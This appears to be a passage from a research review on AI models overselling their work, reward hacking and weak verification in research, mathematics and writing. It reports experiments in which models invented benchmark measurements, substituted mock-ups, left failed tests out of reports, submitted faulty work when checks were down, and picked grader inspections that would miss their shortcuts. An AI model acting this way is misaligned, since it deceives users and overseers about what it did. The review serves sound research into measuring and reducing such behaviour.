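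According to Greenblatt, many people at AI companies believe that current systems try to do what they are supposed to do. Anthropic's published assessments are much more favourable than his experience. The company described Claude Mythos Preview, which followed Opus 4.6, as its best-aligned model so far on essentially every dimension it could measure. Greenblatt accepts that his unusual tasks explain part of the difference, but he suspects that Anthropic has fitted its models too closely to its own measurements and that commercial incentives may lead it to understate problems. The behaviour he describes appears mostly near the limit of a model's ability, so a fixed set of test tasks may reveal less of it as models improve and the tasks get easier.

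He gave a probability of about 70% that within a year the behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer one of the main obstacles to using the models, and 45% that it would be virtually eliminated. These forecasts concern tasks that would be as difficult for future models as his were for Opus 4.6. He thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist in the work that is hardest to check, where experts often disagree, programs can't help, and checking may be little easier than doing the work. One of his reasons is that companies have a stronger incentive to fix the faults that customers notice than to fix the rest.

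### From anecdotes to counts

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, collected incidents more systematically in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. According to BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, METR catalogued 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, and scored each for overreach and for deception. It found both in 25 of them. In five, the agents took steps that could have fooled even a careful human reviewer. The catalogue shows that overreach and misreporting often occur together. But it includes only known incidents, and the ones most likely to be missing are those that fooled everyone, so it can't show how often agents misreport ordinary work.

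A small experiment from August 2026 counted how often AI models failed at an everyday research task. A developer had asked an AI assistant to improve a spam filter by adding new example messages to its instructions, but the assistant had copied messages from the test set. This raises the test score without improving the filter on new messages. The developer then gave a similar request to four models, 20 times each. After each reply, the developer sent a second message saying that some examples looked identical to the test cases and asking for new ones.

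| Model | Runs that copied test messages | Copying runs that disclosed it | Copying runs that copied again after the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 of 20 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 20 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 of 20 | 2 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| Qwen3-coder | 15 of 20 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

Claude Sonnet 5 copied no messages outright, but some of its examples closely followed the pattern of the test messages. The four models were not the most advanced available, and one task is little evidence about research in general. The design is still useful because it separates apparent from actual success. The developer proposes giving each task two scorers, one that measures what a typical user would look at and one that inspects how the agent got its result. The difference between the two scores would measure how much of an agent's success is only apparent. But on a hard-to-check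 task, somebody would still have to supply the second scorer.

A larger set of experiments, also from August 2026, tested 20 models for misleading reports. In one task, a model had to fix a fault and confirm that all the tests passed, but the tests couldn't run. In another, it had to describe its changes to a program after one of those changes had made a test fail. The researchers counted how often the model's reply left out the problem.

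The researchers studied the model DeepSeek v4 Pro most closely. One task was to make a program draw a chart in under 150 milliseconds without changing its appearance. In one run the computer was overloaded, so the model never obtained a reliable measurement below the limit. When the researchers repeated the final step of this run 100 times, the model reported invented measurements 38 times. They then had an automated reviewer ask whether anyone had verified the speed, and the model invented measurements in 109 of 691 replies. In a separate task, the model had to provide a screenshot, but the software for taking one was missing. In 22 of 175 runs, it substituted a mock-up without telling the user.

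The first two figures come from repeating one troublesome run. They show that DeepSeek v4 Pro's invention of measurements wasn't a single accident, but they don't estimate how often it happens in normal use.

The researchers also asked each of the 20 models for a command in a computer tool that doesn't exist. Models that often made up a command also tended to cheat on a programming task whose tests were impossible to pass honestly. Some models may therefore have a general tendency to bluff, both in single answers and in long tasks. But the correlation came mainly from models at the two extremes and disappeared among those in the middle. Models from OpenAI and Google tended to do both, while Claude Opus 4.5 did little of either, so the correlation may reflect which faults each company worked hardest to remove. The researchers thought that leaving a failed test out of a report was a cleaner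 measure of overconfidence, and this had a weaker relationship with cheating.

### Habit, self-persuasion and thinking about the grader

An agent might misreport its work out of habit, because similar reports scored well in training. It might first reason that the work is good enough. Or it might estimate what its grader will notice and tailor the report to that. Any of these could produce the same misleading report, but how the agent reacts to a change in the chance of being caught should depend on the cause.

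In the chart experiment, DeepSeek v4 Pro had instructions to submit its work only if it succeeded, and otherwise to undo its changes. It could see that the automatic test of the chart's speed and appearance was temporarily out of service. In one run, the model got under the time limit by changing how the chart looked, noted in its reasoning that the automatic checks wouldn't detect this, and submitted the work as a success. Behaviour like this occurred in only 2 of 77 runs.

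The researchers restarted this run many times from just before the decision. When they added a message that the test was working again, the model stopped submitting the faulty chart. When the message said that the test was still out of service, the model's behaviour changed little. The model was therefore responding to the prospect of a check, rather than habitually submitting whatever it had produced.

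In the run on the overloaded computer, the model's measurements ranged from 164 to 811 milliseconds. It then took the 129 milliseconds it had measured for one stage of the work, added a guess of 20 for everything else, and concluded that the total of 149 met the limit. When the researchers restarted this run, the model submitted its work in 73 of 96 attempts with the test out of service and in 55 of 57 with the test restored. Its reasoning showed no concern about being caught.

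The researchers describe this as motivated reasoning. The convenient total supports that description, as does their finding that the model gamed the task more than ten times as often when unreliable measurements gave it an excuse. The model's response to the restored test is weaker evidence, because an honest but hopeful programmer might do the same. If a working test will check the result, submitting it is a reasonable way to find out whether it meets the limit, and the model sometimes reasoned that it could try again if the test failed.

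GPT-OSS-120B, the OpenAI model that Mahmoud and colleagues used as their strong judge, showed more signs of deliberate deception. After runs where it had taken a shortcut, the researchers asked it whether the task was fully complete and correct. On one task, it acknowledged in its private reasoning 92% of the time that the task wasn't, but admitted this in its reply only 33% of the time. On another task, the figures were 62% and 15%. When it could choose how much of its work a grader would inspect, it almost always picked the inspection that would miss the shortcut if it had taken one, and always picked the more thorough inspection if it had done the work properly.

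The closing reports look more like habit than deliberate deception. When models invented measurements or left out a failure, their reasoning beforehand usually contained no plan to mislead anyone, and often little more than a decision to summarise the work. The researchers suggest that models may write misleading reports because reward models scored such reports highly in training. If so, monitoring a model's reasoning would not reveal the deception. However, written reasoning can be incomplete, so the absence of a stated plan doesn't prove there was none.

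Vivid statements in a model's written reasoning can also have little effect on what it does. In the programming task with an impossible test, DeepSeek v4 Pro sometimes resolved to submit an honest solution and then wrote that it wanted to pass. When the researchers had it replace such sentences with different ones, cheating fell by only about 5 percentage points, and the true effect may have been zero. The circumstances had a larger effect. The model cheated much more often when one failed test meant no reward than when it received partial credit. Letting it ask the user a question cut the cheating rate from 12.2% to 0.4%.

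*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on multi-step tasks where they could take shortcuts such as skipping verification. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the models gave an explicit rationale in 72% of the reward hacking episodes Thaman found, and often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. The models may have persuaded themselves, but they may also have learned which justifications graders accept.

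All three explanations can be true of the same model. DeepSeek v4 Pro responded to the prospect of a check in one run and argued itself past the time limit in another. None of these experiments shows which explanation fits Greenblatt's cases. The researchers note that they studied fairly blatant gaming and caught Claude models gaming their tasks less often, whereas Greenblatt's examples were mostly subtler and came from Claude.

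### Training a model to hold opposite beliefs about its grader

If an experiment tells a model that a grader will inspect its work, the model may suspect a test and behave differently. In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, published a way round this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses a well-known example of a game-playing program to introduce the problem that different goals can produce the same behaviour. The program's developers rewarded it for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. As long as the coin stays there, nobody can tell the difference from the program's behaviour. Similarly, whenever a grader rewards what the user wants, a model that does what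 the grader rewards looks just like one that does what the user wants.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what the grader prefers. This definition doesn't require the model to mention the grader or to want reward in any humanlike sense.

To measure reward-seeking, the researchers train two copies of the same model on made-up documents that resemble ordinary text. The two sets of documents match, except that they imply opposite things about what graders prefer. Both copies then do the same task, in which the grader's supposed preference can conflict with what a user or developer wants. Suppose one copy has learned that graders like short programs and the other that they like long ones. If the first writes a short program 70% of the time and the second 40% of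 the time, the 30-point difference comes from their beliefs about the grader. If both do so 55% of the time, those beliefs made no overall difference on this task. (These percentages are invented.)

The researchers checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to reward hack, which became much more sensitive to beliefs about the grader. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Apollo Research reports that these versions often sided with the grader over users or developers, both on coding tasks and on tasks that tested alignment. The tendency increased during training.

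This is the strongest evidence that a model can take its grader into account flexibly. Reading documents about what graders like wouldn't change a fixed habit, such as always writing a long list of achievements. The increase over training also fits the idea that reinforcement learning teaches models to pay attention to whatever produces the score.

However, the study did not directly link reward-seeking to overselling. It measured whose preferences the models followed, not whether they described unfinished work honestly, and it examined intermediate versions of one older model without the safety training that a released product receives. In a forum discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one of the researchers said that the method could probably measure other tendencies, such as sycophancy, but that the team hadn't explored this much.

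A model's sensitivity to the grader also doesn't show what it is ultimately pursuing. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motivations are at least as plausible as a desire for reward itself. A model that seeks a high reward on the current task could react to the same documents in the same way as one that seeks to make its work look successful. The two might behave differently when no grader is present, as is the case for most users.

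### Low cheating rates in the newest models

Recent tests suggest that developers can reduce at least the more obvious cheating. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from Gray Swan, an AI security company that says it funds its public evaluations independently. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking, at 0.8%, and OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the same rates.

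The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a separate benchmark called CheatBench. The figures in the right-hand column come from IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*.

| Developer | Rate in Gray Swan's tracker | Rate in CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Not among the two lowest |
| Anthropic | 4.1% (Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2) | 11% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
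| Meta | – | 39% (Muse Spark 1.3) |
| xAI | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | 78% (Grok) |
| Google | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 75% (Gemini) |
| DeepSeek | – | 75% |

Claude models cheated far less than Grok or Gemini models in both tests, so the differences between developers are probably real. The results for OpenAI models were less consistent. Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Spark 1.3 had the two lowest rates in CheatBench, so any OpenAI model in that comparison cheated at least 39% of the time. The two tests may have used different OpenAI versions, but their tasks also differed, and a low cheating rate on one set of tasks evidently doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models tried to cheat in an earlier test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In that test's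 cybersecurity tasks, the agent had to find a hidden string of text, so the researchers could check both the answer and how the agent reached it.

Test designers can count cheating only if they know what it would look like and can tell whether the model really completed the task. A literature review based on a hasty reading of its sources may not exploit any identifiable loophole. Low cheating rates are therefore good evidence that a model will avoid known shortcuts, and they are consistent with Greenblatt's forecast that the more noticeable problems would shrink. But they have little bearing on his prediction about work that even experts struggle to judge.

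A low cheating rate can also mean that a model has learned to hide its cheating. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's developers, warned in IT Brew that training may inadvertently teach models to cover their tracks, because evading the monitor can be the most efficient way to get the reward. A test that closely inspects the finished work can partly guard against this. Mazeika's team first noticed cheating in an earlier benchmark of real freelance projects, where an agent might use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering. A client could expose that by asking for the underlying 3D model. But if an agent skipped half of the research for a market analysis, no single file would reveal the omission to the client.

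## Research ideas, papers and proofs

Scientists often have to judge work they can't fully check, usually by peer review, in which other specialists read a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how unreliable this can be. In 2014 and 2021, the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A rerun of the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

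Some parts of science have a verifier. A proof checker can test a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, and a stopwatch can test a claim to train a model faster. Kirgis and colleagues cite several tasks with a fixed measure of success at which AI agents have beaten human experts, including training small language models. Simulations can also serve as verifiers where they are accurate enough, but nobody can build one that accurate in fields such as medicine. Reviewers must judge whether an idea is new, whether a question matters, and whether an experiment is a fair test, because no program can settle these things.

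Weak research from an AI system may result from training against such judgements, from the model's inability to do better, or from a human author who wants a publication. Most studies of AI-assisted research don't compare the same model before and after training on a known reward, so they can show that work is worse than it looks but not why.

### Ideas on paper and in practice

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, paid 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one proposal each, on topics such as reducing a language model's bias or factual errors by changing its prompts. A system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics, and a language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style. In a small test, experts could not tell the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones. A group of 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews without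 knowing where the ideas came from.

Reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ideas, at 5.64 out of 10 compared with 4.84. This result held whether the analysis averaged over reviews, ideas or reviewers. The differences in feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall quality were not statistically significant.

However, the study compared selected AI ideas with fairly ordinary human ones. The system generated 4,000 ideas per topic, but only about 200 were distinct. It then picked the best by having Claude compare them in pairs. Most human participants thought of their idea during the study, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The AI proposals were also about 30% longer, which may have made them look more thorough.

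Claude was not a reliable judge of these ideas. Given one accepted and one rejected conference paper, both rewritten as proposals, it identified the accepted one 71.4% of the time. But it was right only 53.3% of the time, barely better than chance, when separating the ideas reviewers had rated highest from those they had rated lowest. The reviewers agreed with one another only 56.1% of the time on a similar measure. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) also cites evidence that language models reviewing papers concentrate on technical validity and say too little about novelty.

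Human ratings would also be an incomplete reward. Reviewers' overall scores rose with excitement (a correlation of 0.85) and novelty (0.73) but had almost no relationship with feasibility (0.10). Training a model on these scores would therefore do very little to reward feasible ideas.

In the 2025 follow-up, researchers carried out 24 ideas from AI and 19 from humans. Si and colleagues recruited 58 reviewers to score the finished projects.

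| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas on paper | AI ideas carried out | Human ideas on paper | Human ideas carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. Even their novelty score fell by about a point, although running an experiment can't change how new an idea is. The human ideas' novelty score stayed the same, so harsher reviewing in general can't explain the fall.

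Chance may explain part of the difference. In the full 2024 study, reviewers expected the AI ideas to be only about 0.4 points more effective than the human ones, but among the 43 ideas that researchers carried out, the gap was 1.2 points. If the extra 0.8 points came from chance in the original ratings, a second round of ratings would probably have removed them, even without any experiments. That would account for less than half of the 1.8-point difference between the falls in effectiveness scores for AI and human ideas.

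Reviewers' comments help explain the rest. When judging only the written idea, they often assumed that the method would work, and one said an idea would be exciting "if the experiments show significant improvements". They noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and small effects once they saw results.

One AI-generated proposal was to recruit native speakers of several languages to rate a model's answers, and a reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea replaced the native speakers with a language model to save time and money, and a reviewer of the finished project criticised the lack of human ratings. The same thing happened with five other AI ideas and none of the human ones. Leaving out all six did not change the study's conclusions, so such impractical plans explain only a little of the gap.

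Training on reviewers' ratings could encourage a language model to propose expensive studies, because they are easy to propose and can impress a reviewer. But Si and colleagues did not train a model on ratings. Their system may have proposed such studies because it imitated the ambitious work in published papers, or because it could not foresee what an experiment would involve.

### Training a model to write research plans

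Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model on judgements of plans that nobody had carried out. They started with 6,872 machine learning papers from major conferences. A language model turned each paper into a research goal and a rubric of ten requirements that a good plan should meet. One goal was to find a way to automatically improve the documentation that language models use when they operate software tools. Its rubric required, among other things, that the method work with many tools.

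Goel and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters. The model wrote each plan without seeing the rubric, and a frozen copy of it then graded the plan using the rubric and a reference solution. The researchers reasoned that grading with this extra information is easier than planning without it, so a model could learn from a copy of itself. A plan earned credit for a requirement only if the relevant part also followed seven general guidelines, which included being specific, well justified and economical. The reward was the share of requirements met. Plans grew longer and longer in early experiments, so the researchers penalised any plan over 750 words.

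For 100 goals, they then had 25 machine learning experts compare plans from before and after training. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes for each comparison.

| What the experts compared | Share preferring the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Meeting the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely research outcomes | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Clarity about what to do | 43.7% |
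| Feasibility | 36.4% |

Human experts also judged the plans better overall after training, with average usefulness rising from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10, but the plans became less feasible and probably a little less clear. Their ratings are better evidence of improvement than a higher score from the training judge, because the experts had no part in the training.

The reward probably caused the loss of feasibility. During training, the frozen copy gave the plans higher and higher marks for economy, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave them lower ones. Claude is a stronger model that had helped select the training data but did not supply the rewards. After about 120 steps, Claude's overall scores also stopped keeping up with the frozen copy's, which continued to rise. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which Goel and colleagues suspect was inflating the frozen copy's scores.

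They therefore used the version from step 100 for their main results. The experts' 70% applies to a model whose training was stopped in time, and they were not asked about the later plans. Of the studies of research work described here, this one gives the clearest evidence of optimising a proxy, because its researchers tracked one model through training on a known reward. The evidence of later decline, though, comes from another language model.

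The training also seemed to work for medical papers and for recent preprints (papers posted online before peer review) in eight other subject areas, with relative gains of 12–22%. But a panel of three language models judged those results, and its agreement with the experts on the machine learning plans was only 0.30 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

A model trained only on medical goals improved by 15% on machine learning goals, and it did better on the preprints than a model trained on preprints. Goel and colleagues conclude that it had learned what is generally desirable in a research plan, but it may also have learned what language models generally rate highly.

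Nobody carried out the plans. The experts expected the trained model's plans to lead to better research, but in the study by Si and colleagues, forecasts of this kind were too favourable to the AI ideas.

### Agents that did the work but not the research

Some AI systems now also run the experiments and write the papers. Sakana, an AI company, submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 for review at a 2025 conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues argue that we can learn little from such acceptances, because papers are easy to generate and a developer can submit many and report only the successes. If reviewers accept a weak paper 10% of the time, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

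Kirgis and colleagues instead took two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, and gave each paper's central question to an AI agent. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and extra computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as if for a conference.

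They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had completed all the engineering. They had surveyed the literature, fixed faults in their computing environment, run hundreds of experiments and produced finished manuscripts. The original authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ones.

The agents tested those hypotheses on small datasets that were artificial or hand-picked, and when the hypotheses failed, the agents wrongly took the failures as final. The agent with the tabular data ruled out six approaches within 14 hours. It had about 110 hours left but never changed direction, and it wrote a paper arguing that no such approach could work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts.

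The agents could ask AI reviewers for comments as they worked. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds, and identified many of the faults that human reviewers later raised. But it listed serious faults alongside trivial ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, without redesigning the experiments. David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personas, found the text "dense and heavily hedged".

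Ryan Greenblatt observed overselling in agents, but Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code of the agents in their study and found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented results to make a paper more attractive. These agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. On five occasions, a subagent (an assistant launched by the main agent) invented or misrepresented a result. The main agent had instructions to double-check such work and caught the error every time.

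Some of the collaborators thought that settling on a negative result so early was similar to reward hacking. It doesn't meet the study's definition, which requires deceiving the reviewer into giving a high score for an unsupported result. It doesn't fit a broader definition well either, since the agents' own reviewer never accepted the papers. Lack of ability seems a more likely explanation, though the set-up may have contributed, because the agents had to produce a paper and could not report failure instead.

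Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The core research team says that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which could have affected the design. A rerun of the tabular question with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same faults.

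Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers might be good enough to use as a reward, since they recognised weak drafts. But they acknowledge that a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well, because neither agent wrote a good paper. The most lenient AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight in their final reports. Training against a group of reviewers could similarly favour work that satisfies the most lenient one.

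### Faults that readers of a paper can't see

The original authors could judge the agents' work in detail because they had spent months on the same questions. Most reviewers have only the finished paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for faults that a finished paper would not show. To prevent the systems from relying on remembered results, the researchers invented a task in which a program has to discover a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes.

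In one experiment, each system had to choose four of 20 datasets on which to test its method. When The AI Scientist v2 had access to the best previous score on each dataset, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest fifth, compared with 18.0% without those scores. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy datasets, but in 82.4% of its choices it took the first four on the list, regardless of which datasets they were. A reader who saw only the four results could not tell whether a system had chosen easy datasets, which makes a method look better, or had carelessly taken the first four.

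In another experiment, the researchers deliberately corrupted 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, so a valid test should give an accuracy of no more than about 80% or 70%. Neither system cheated by training on the test data. But in some runs the systems tested their method on a small part of the data, or on data they had made up, and the resulting papers sometimes did not mention it. One Agent Laboratory paper reported 71% accuracy where the limit was 70%. Such a small excess could be due to luck, but the code showed that the system had used only some of the data.

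The systems also had to decide which of their experiments to report. Luo and colleagues ranked five experiments from best to worst, then swapped the test scores so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test score, and vice versa. Researchers are supposed to choose a method before looking at its test score, so the swap should have made no difference. But both systems favoured experiments with high test scores, even when the training and validation results were weak.

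Choosing the experiment with the best test results is a form of best-of-n sampling, so a paper that reports only the winner overstates how well its method will work on new data. The proxy is part of each system's design, because its internal scoring had access to the test results, and the bias arose without further training. It is less clear why the systems used undisclosed data. Luo and colleagues blame internal feedback that favours quick solutions with high scores, but in one case the reason recorded in the system's log was faster prototyping.

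Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to identify which projects contained faults. It was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it saw only the finished paper, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. A reward based on the paper alone would therefore barely penalise these faults, as Lang and colleagues' theory of raters with partial information predicts. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for automated research. Both systems relied on models that are now old, so the rates may be different today.

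### When polished language stops being a sign of quality

Human authors can also use a language model to make a weak study look stronger. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 2.1 million preprints posted to three online archives between January 2018 and June 2024. They trained a detector on abstracts written before ChatGPT and on GPT-3.5's rewrites of them, then used it to find abstracts that a model had probably helped write.

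After authors began using language models, they posted 36% to 60% more papers than similar authors who did not, depending on the archive. The increase was generally largest for researchers with Asian names, many of whom probably write in English as a second language, so much of the increase may come from removing an unfair language barrier.

The researchers then compared the complexity of each paper's writing, measured by the length of its sentences and words, with whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published it by June 2024. Among papers without signs of AI assistance, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to be. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference.

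Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex language used to be a rough sign of careful work and that AI assistance has reversed this. A reviewer who still relies on complex language as a sign of quality will overrate some weak papers. However, the reviewers in the study gave the more complex AI-assisted papers lower scores, so they don't seem to have been fooled on average. Readers who look only at the abstract may be at greater risk of being misled.

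The study is observational, and the researchers say it does not establish cause. Publication is a proxy for quality, and some good preprints from 2024 would not have had time to appear in a journal, although controlling for the month of posting did not change the result. The detector also tends to miss authors who edit the model's text heavily. Among the papers it flagged, very complex writing may indicate that the author edited little and was perhaps equally careless about the research.

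These findings don't show that training on human approval made the models' prose complex. The models may have learned it from published papers, and authors rushing to publish could produce the same pattern with a model not trained on ratings. The data also predate models that reason at length and search the literature.

### Citations that exist and citations that don't

The study by Kusumegi and colleagues is more favourable to AI assistance on citations. After adopting language models, authors were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and they cited slightly newer work. But these figures cover only citations that the researchers could match to a real publication, so they don't show how many references were made up. Some members of the team are studying invented citations in a separate project, according to AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026).

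A search can show that a language model invented a citation, but not why. The model may have produced a plausible title because it couldn't recall a real one. Training may also have rewarded it for supplying evidence, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, where models defended wrong answers with fabricated quotations. An invented reference gets published only if neither the authors nor the reviewers look it up.

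Searching for cited titles also can't show whether a real publication supports the claim it is cited for, or whether the paper leaves out an important one. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' papers cited 36 and 16 works, while the original papers on the same questions cited 69 and 52.

### Proofs and what a proof checker settles

Mathematics should be easier to judge, because a proof is either valid or not. But tests and training in mathematics have often scored only the final answer, and a model can reach the right answer by a bad argument. A model asked to count the ways to tile a floor, for example, can work out a few small cases, guess the pattern and give the right number without proving anything.

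*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov et al., 2025) tested language models on the six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The models had to write full proofs, which experienced judges graded. The best model earned about a quarter of the marks, and the others each earned less than 5%. Models of the same generation did well on competitions that score only final answers. The tested models presented their failed proofs as solutions, whereas human competitors usually know when they haven't solved a problem. Rewarding final answers in training may have encouraged this, but the test can't separate that effect from a lack of skill at writing proofs.

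Models have since become much better at proofs. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems whose solutions they had found but not released. Scientific American reported that AI systems could produce confident proofs in this first round, but that the challenge also exposed their limitations. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents attempts at all ten problems and notes that their correctness is hard to establish without expert review. A second set of problems followed by June, and Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best model got "six or seven" of the ten basically right. The uncertain count suggests that even specialists who have seen a solution may need judgement to grade a different one.

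A formal proof removes much of this uncertainty. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from the summer of 2026, presents full or partial solutions to open problems, produced by an internal version of Astra, which OpenAI described as its next major model. The model also translated each argument into Lean so that a proof checker could test every step. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had tried without success. This would be a serious omission in experimental research, but a proof that passes the checker is valid however many other attempts failed, so the missing number matters only for estimating how capable the model is.

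A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from the formal statement of a problem, but a person has to confirm that the statement means what the mathematicians intended. For example, any claim about all even prime numbers greater than 2 is trivially true, because there are none. If a mistake in translating a hard problem into formal language produced a claim like this, the checker would accept the proof.

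It also can't judge whether a result is new or whether a paper credits earlier work. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, some mathematicians objected to the academic rigour of the ten results. Miller (2026), in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, criticised the manuscripts for citing earlier research poorly. The human authors prepared these manuscripts with the model, so they share responsibility for the faults.

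An earlier case was more clearly a human error. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Olson (2025) reports in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had found existing answers on the internet. The executive was wrong to call the problems unsolved, whether or not the answers were right, and he later deleted the post.

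## Writing, where quality is a matter of judgement

The quality of a short story, or of an essay's style, may consist entirely of readers' approval. It is hard to say what would make either one good if every reader disliked it, whereas a formal proof is valid whether or not anyone likes it. If quality in this kind of writing is only approval, then a model that learned to please its readers would be writing well, and its behaviour would not count as reward hacking.

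Critics who call a model's prose hollow need evidence that doesn't assume their own taste is right. Such evidence could be that a reader who was impressed by a paragraph at a glance finds it empty on a slow second reading. It could also be that casual readers disagree with people who have spent years studying the form, or that the model's pieces are all alike, since a story can seem original until the reader sees ten more by the same model.

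Rereading is arguably the fairest of these tests, because it compares a reader's second judgement only with her own first one. Researchers seem to have hardly tried it on fiction. It would also need a comparison group, because some preferences would probably change on a second reading whatever the text was like. Most participants in Wu's experiment did not object when an answer they had rejected was presented as their choice. A fall in approval would suggest that the trained model's writing is hollow only if it were larger than the fall for other writing.

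### How a taste for the familiar narrows a model

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) suggest why training on human preferences makes a model's writing less varied. Psychologists have found that people tend to like familiar, easily processed text. If raters share this tendency, they will favour the more predictable of two equally good answers, a preference the researchers call typicality bias. They measure how typical an answer is by the probability that a base model, one trained only to predict text, assigns to it.

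Suppose that raters' approval of an answer y is

r(y) = q(y) + a log p(y),

where q(y) is the answer's true quality, p(y) is its probability under the starting model, and a is the size of the bonus for being typical. If RLHF also penalises KL divergence with a weight b, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to p(y) × e^(r(y)/b), as in Shapira and colleagues' model. Substituting the formula for r(y) turns this into

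p(y)^(1 + a/b) × e^(q(y)/b).

The second factor is the same for all equally good answers. Among them, training therefore raises each answer's original probability to the power 1 + a/b and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a/b is 1, so the power is 2, and the starting model uses one phrasing 60% of the time and another, equally good one 40% of the time. The squares of these probabilities are 0.36 and 0.16, so after training the model uses the two phrasings about 69% and 31% of the time.

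The effect is much larger when there are many alternatives. If a model uses one metaphor 20% of the time and 80 others 1% of the time each, the same training raises the first metaphor's share to 83%, even though no rater disliked any of the others. A clearly better answer can still win, so the bias matters most for requests with many good answers, such as "tell me a joke".

A more accurate reward model wouldn't help, because the raters really do have this preference. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that collecting more comparisons doesn't remove it either.

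To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings, raters usually found the more typical answer more helpful. When an answer went from clearly less typical than the other to clearly more typical (a change of two standard deviations), its predicted chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points. In four other datasets, the preferred answer was also the more typical one in more than half of pairs, by 4 to 12 percentage points.

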